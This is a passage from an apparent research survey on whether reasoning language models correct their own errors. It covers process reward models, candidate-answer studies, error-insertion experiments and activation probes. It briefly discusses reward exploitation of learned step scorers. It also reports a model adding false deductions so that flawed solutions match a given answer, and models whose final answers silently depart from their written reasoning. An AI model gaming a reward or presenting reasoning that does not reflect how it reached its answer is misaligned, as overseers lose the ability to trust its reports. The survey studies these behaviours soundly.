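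Later work partly answers these objections. Qu and colleagues use whole episodes, so they don't need a fine-grained definition of a step. They also measure progress by checking actual answers, so there is no learned scorer to exploit. This check works only for problems with known answers.

LeanPRM labels the steps of proofs, which have no final answer to compare. A model writes each step in ordinary language and in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. Lean finds the first step that fails, and another model filters out failures caused only by the formal syntax. This gave 152,000 step labels without human annotators, but some of the labels are wrong. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps flagged for the two most common types of mathematical error and judged 26 of them sound.

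Several methods try to prevent exploitation by tying step rewards to outcomes. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels and the model's own samples, so it needs no step labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists two more methods. PURE bases a step's credit on the lowest step score instead of the sum. In the earlier example, the retraction gets 0.5 if the minimum covers only the current and later steps, but 0.1 if it covers the whole solution. Posterior-GRPO, a method for code, rewards the reasoning only when the program passes its tests. A model then gains nothing from plausible reasoning that leads to a broken program, but it also gets no credit for a good repair if a later mistake makes the program fail.

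## Whether trained models correct their answers or restate them

Reasoning models often state an answer well before they finish writing, then keep checking it. *First Try Matters* uses these candidate answers to separate corrections from restatements. If the first candidate is wrong and the final answer is right, the model corrected itself. If the answer never changes, the later text only restated it, even if that text expresses doubts. The study used 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems.

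### After the first candidate answer

A language model marked each line in a trace that contained a possible answer, and a program checked whether each answer was right. Over 90% of the stretches between consecutive answers were confirmations, in which a right answer stayed right or the same wrong answer was repeated. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

Those shares understate how often the models correct mistakes, because most first candidates were right and needed no correction. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first candidate to the final answer, depending on the model. The share of answers that changed from wrong to right must be at least as large as this net gain, so the models corrected at least 7% to 19% of their wrong first answers. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

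The gain also varied between problem sets, as these results for Qwen3-8B show. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Problem set | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net gain (points) | Lowest possible fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | +0.4 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | +2.9 | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | +1.2 | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | +7.6 | 28% |
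| MATH (500 problems) | 92.2% | 97.4% | +5.2 | 67% |

The 67% for MATH is probably too high. If the extractor mistook a partial result for an answer, the trace would seem to contain a wrong answer that the model later fixed. Human reviewers rejected about 6% of a sample of the marked candidates, which is close to the 7.8% of MATH problems on which Qwen3-8B's first candidate was wrong.

The researchers also tested what happens without the later text, by training a small model to detect the first candidate answer and end the reasoning there. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and its traces became 29.9% shorter. That 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5-point gain found by comparing first and final answers. The two tests gave different results on individual problem sets, with early stopping lowering accuracy by 4.2 points on AIME 2024 but only 3.0 on MATH, so the figures for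 each set are rough.

Models also did more of this checking on easier problems. Magistral-Small's traces contained an average of 9.3 candidate answers each on MATH and 3.9 on AIME 2024.

### Training on more reflection

To see what models learn from reflection, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces that stated the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting the traces at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, and had the original model write a final answer from there. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with six candidates per trace covered about half as many problems as the set with one.

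Models trained on six candidates per trace still scored higher. The table shows how much of that gain came from better first answers and how much from better use of the text after them. It gives the same breakdown for two models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Total gain (points) | From first answers | From later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six candidates instead of one, traces by Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
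| Six candidates instead of one, traces by DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 2.65 | 1.15 |
| Reinforcement learning, MiroMind-M1 7B | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, MiroMind-M1 32B | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 |

The training sets could hardly have taught a model to change a wrong answer. According to the paper, every trace solves its problem, so a trace cut at its first candidate answer must have had a correct one. The additional text mostly confirmed answers that were already right. The researchers suggest that reflective traces help the model get similar problems right the first time by showing several ways to solve a problem.

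A second experiment tested correction more directly. For each of 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace that changed a wrong candidate answer to a right one and another that only confirmed right candidates. They built five training sets in which the share of corrective traces ranged from 0% to 100%. After training, the chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. It did not rise with the share of corrective traces, and Qwen's lowest figure came from the 100% set. This is good evidence that imitating such traces doesn't teach a model to change wrong answers, at least for these two models. It is weaker evidence about correcting single steps, since the traces in the 0% set could also contain steps that the model withdrew.

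The reinforcement learning results may hide a small improvement in correction, because a model with better first answers has fewer errors left to fix. Suppose first-answer accuracy rises from 60.0% to 67.7% and the net gain from revision rises from 3.0 to 3.1 points. If revision breaks no right answers, the share of wrong first answers that it fixes rises from 7.5% to 9.6%.

### Repairs before the first answer

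The main limit of *First Try Matters* is that it doesn't measure corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54", corrects it and only then states an answer, the correction counts towards first-answer accuracy. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,300 tokens before its first candidate and 3,700 after it, so the method leaves out any corrections in about three quarters of the reasoning. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from better error correction. The failure-prefix experiments described earlier show that training can improve recovery from a wrong start.

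*FoE* suggests that models correct errors more readily before their first answer than after it. The paper took errors from the first fifth of Qwen3-8B's traces and inserted a prompt later in the trace to tell the model there was a mistake. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model repaired the error in 67.1% of cases. In another 32.4%, it made a cosmetic revision, editing the text but still reasoning from the error. When the prompt came during later solutions to the same problem, 64.2% of the responses were cosmetic and 31.1% left the error alone, so only about 5% were real repairs. Distance may explain part of this drop, since the model had by then written much more text based on the error. Because the model was told about the mistake, the test doesn't show how often it would have noticed one itself.

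*FoE* also reports that later solutions do more harm than good. Among Qwen3-8B's AIME 2025 cases that were not right throughout, 15.5% went from right to wrong and 5.4% from wrong to right. *First Try Matters* found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same problems. The results may differ because *FoE* compares whole solutions, whereas *First Try Matters* compares the first candidate answer with the final one. A model that tries a second method, gets a wrong result and goes back to its correct first answer might count as misled in *FoE* but unharmed in *First Try Matters*.

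### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for any point in a trace where the model drops one strategy for another, whether or not it has stated an answer. They used GPT-4o to label more than a million traces, most of them from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. A shift had to include an explicit cue such as "wait" as well as a change of plan. They found shifts in 6.31% of the traces.

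For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and those without one 16.44%. These pooled figures are misleading because about 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. The mathematics results are more informative, and there the accuracy gap shrank by more than half when comparing traces on the same problem. On cryptic crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, at 20.1% against 9.6%, but comparing traces on the same problem reduced this advantage to three points, which could be chance.

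Even on a single problem, a useful shift can look harmful, because a model may change strategy only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for one problem:

- 60 contain no error, and 36 of them end with the right answer (60%).
- 20 contain an error and no shift, and one ends with the right answer (5%).
- 20 contain an error followed by a shift, and four end with the right answer (20%).

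Shifting makes recovery four times as likely, yet traces with a shift are correct 20% of the time, compared with 46% for traces without one. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would have to compare traces that already contain the same error.

The models d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used also limit their findings. Those they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, but their setup probably didn't let it reason as it normally does. It solved only about half of the MATH problems, while a later version reached 98.4% in *First Try Matters*.

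### When a second look helps

Prompting the small Qwen model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to reconsider unprompted. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's two-pass experiment, described earlier, the second pass fixed about 23% of the wrong mathematics answers and broke about 23% of the right ones. Because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

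The gain was larger when the model had been uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for one token is

H = − Σ p × log p,

summed over every token the model could write next, where p is that token's probability. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Shifts that the model made without a cue did not reliably help, even in the fifth of traces with the highest entropy.

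*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also found that whether reflection helps depends on how likely the model is to be wrong. On medium-difficulty questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge question set, prompting the model to reflect helped when most of its sampled answers were wrong and often hurt when at least half were right. On hard questions, it hurt only when every sampled answer was right.

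A second attempt can also succeed without fixing the original fault. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new trick questions of the kind used in a psychological test. When a question broke the rules, the model had to explain the failure and try again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%. But retrying each failed question at the original success rate would give about 41%, and 81% of the classified failures were followed by a failure of the same type. Only failed questions were retried, so reflection couldn't make a good question worse.

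### Newer models on picture puzzles

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven more recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the placement of words stand for a phrase. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E stand for Maine ("M-A-in-E"). The study compared the first answer each model favored with its final answer, using only traces that contained both answers and some reasoning between them.

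| Model | Wrong answers fixed | Fix rate | Right answers broken | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 68 | 5.9% | 0 of 6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 42 | 11.9% | 0 of 2 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 258 | 3.1% | 0 of 52 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 100 | 4.0% | 3 of 73 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 216 | 6.5% | 2 of 37 | 4.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 of 170 | 4.1% | 4 of 70 | 1.2 |
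| Kimi K3 | 18 of 153 | 11.8% | 9 of 169 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 20 of 203 | 9.9% | 4 of 94 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 of 101 | 22.8% | 6 of 101 | 8.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 9 of 230 | 3.9% | 3 of 27 | 2.3 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 3 of 19 | 15.8% | 2 of 113 | 0.8 |

All eleven models had a net gain in correct answers on these puzzles, but only the gains of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Qwen models are clearly larger than chance would produce. Together, the models corrected 115 of 1,560 wrong answers (7.4%) and changed 33 of 744 right answers to wrong ones (4.4%).

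The table doesn't reliably show which model corrects itself best. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.4 points come from only five repairs in 44 usable traces. Claude Opus 4.8, MiniMax M3 and the two GPT models also ran with their reasoning modes off or set to none, so the test doesn't show how well they correct themselves when they reason at length.

Guo and colleagues also found that when a model identified a conflict between its answer and a clue, 33% to 67% of traces contained no effective revision afterwards, depending on the model. A revision counted as effective if it left the model with a better combination of answer and evidence. Some of these traces may not be failures, because a model that already has the right answer may resolve an apparent conflict and keep the answer. In 8% to 60% of cases, models found a better interpretation but failed to keep it.

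In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues stopped two Qwen models just after they had identified a conflict with a wrong answer. Each model then continued either with its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence. Removing the earlier reasoning reduced the share of cases in which Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer from 56.7% to 25.0%, but increased the share in which it found the right answer only from 10.0% to 18.3% (from 6 to 11 of 60 puzzles). It also led to more errors on puzzles that the model had been getting right.

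Models sometimes fail to correct their answers to rebus puzzles because they misread the picture. When Guo and colleagues described the important visual details in words, accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points for the three models they tested. Results on these puzzles may therefore understate how well the same models correct themselves on written problems.

### Recovery from inserted errors

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured how well nine open reasoning models recover from disruptions inserted partway through a trace. They used mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine models could solve. They cut each model's own correct trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and added a disruption such as a wrong step, an invented fact or a passage of unrelated text. The model then continued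 the disrupted trace eight times, and a problem counted as recovered if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

Most of the models recovered on nearly every problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was the weakest. Earlier disruptions did more damage. The two strongest models stayed above 99% when up to five wrong steps were inserted in a row, with reasoning in between.

Recovery depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which had started it. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, recovered on 97.1% of the problems when it took over disrupted traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model recovered on 67.1% when it took over disrupted traces from QwQ-32B.

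These results are far better than the fix rates for models' own errors, probably in large part because of the choice of problems. Each model had already solved the problem, and everything before the inserted error came from a successful attempt. Difficulty also matters. Jia and Mu found that after a number was changed in a solution, Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic problems, even though it had solved those harder problems before the change.

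Training for reasoning seems to help as well. Across three question sets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the inserted error 12% to 66% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did so 3% to 17% of the time. But for DeepSeek, Jia and Mu inserted the errors into the solution it writes after its reasoning section. If that section was still in context, the model could have copied the right value from it instead of detecting the error.

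Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" became more common right after a disruption and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. They were slightly more common in the traces that recovered. To test whether these expressions matter, von Recum and colleagues had another model rewrite the partial trace without changing its content. The rewriting cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from 15.3% to 6.8%, and the original model continued in the same confident style. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the inserted errors.

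This supports the view that doubt helps models recover, but early rewriting also made most models' traces about 60% shorter, and less reasoning could lower accuracy by itself. Adding "Wait" after a disruption is a cleaner test. On the logic problems, it improved recovery from a wrong step by less than one point on average, since most models already recovered. After a passage of unrelated text, it improved recovery by 7 to 21 points, depending on where the passage came.

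Some methods now train directly for this kind of recovery. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) starts from problems that the model solves reliably, corrupts part of the reasoning, and trains the model to reach the right answer anyway. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trains models on their own successful critiques and then rewards useful reflection. It reports better accuracy and corrections, but limited gains from the critiques for models with 1.5 billion parameters. It also warns that a trained model may sometimes try to correct steps that are already right.

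### Right answers with the error left in

A right final answer doesn't prove that the model corrected its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of four models and scored the conclusion of the reasoning section separately from the final answer after it. In one trace, the error 3 + 4 = 6 leads the model to conclude in its reasoning that the answer is $20. The model then gives the right final answer, $18, without mentioning a mistake.

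Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of the MATH cases. On GSM8K, they openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors. Qwen3-4B more often recovered openly, in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and 81.9% of the MATH cases. It recovered silently in 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally and correct it in the final answer. The models could also have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again while writing out the solution. To rule this out, Phan and colleagues hid the question from the model in one test and made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. Silent recovery continued in both cases. Neither test fully rules out this explanation, because the faulty reasoning may still contain the facts needed to redo the calculation.

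Silent recovery is rare when nobody inserts an error. It occurred in less than 2% of the models' ordinary traces, and even when the reasoning was wrong, at most about 11% of traces ended with the right answer. *First Try Matters* likewise found that when reasoning was stopped at a candidate answer, the final answer matched it more than 99.5% of the time. A high rate of silent recovery from inserted errors is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles its own errors.

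A model can also force a faulty solution to fit an answer it has been given. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave models a student's wrong solution and the correct one, and asked them to fix the student's version with as few changes as possible. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the first wrong step in place and added false deductions later so that the last line matched the correct answer. It could do the same step correctly when it solved the problem from scratch.

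In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 69.6% of this model's corrections were sound, compared with more than 93% for most of the others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were correcting faulty solutions that were not their own. The result still matters for training data, because a checker that tests only the final answer would accept these unsound corrections. Several of the fine-tuning methods described earlier select their correction traces by final answer alone.

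### What the visible text leaves open

Inserting an error shows whether the written steps affect the answer, but not whether they describe the computation that produced it. When Gemma 2 9B silently recovers on GSM8K, it may have worked out the right value internally before the error appeared, recalculated it afterwards, or read it from an earlier line. The text would look the same in each case. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that the models may also change course without writing anything that a reader or a judge model would notice, and their count of shifts leaves such changes out. Guo and colleagues express a similar reservation about their labels.

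A model's activations are another source of evidence, but interpreting them depends on labels taken from the text. Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict whether the model would ignore an inserted error, openly correct it or follow it. With labels from simple rules, such as searching for "wait", the probes were 99.9% accurate. With labels from a language model that read the continuations, accuracy on the same activations fell to 75.0%, because much of the first result had come from quirks in the rule-based labels.

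The probes also didn't reveal a way to control the behavior. Pushing the activations along a single direction found by a probe changed almost nothing. Using eight directions at the strongest setting stopped the error from leading to a wrong answer in 14 of 57 cases. Phan and colleagues had more success with a direction computed from silent recoveries. Adding it made models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. This is evidence that the direction affects error detection, but not that models use the same process when they correct their own errors.
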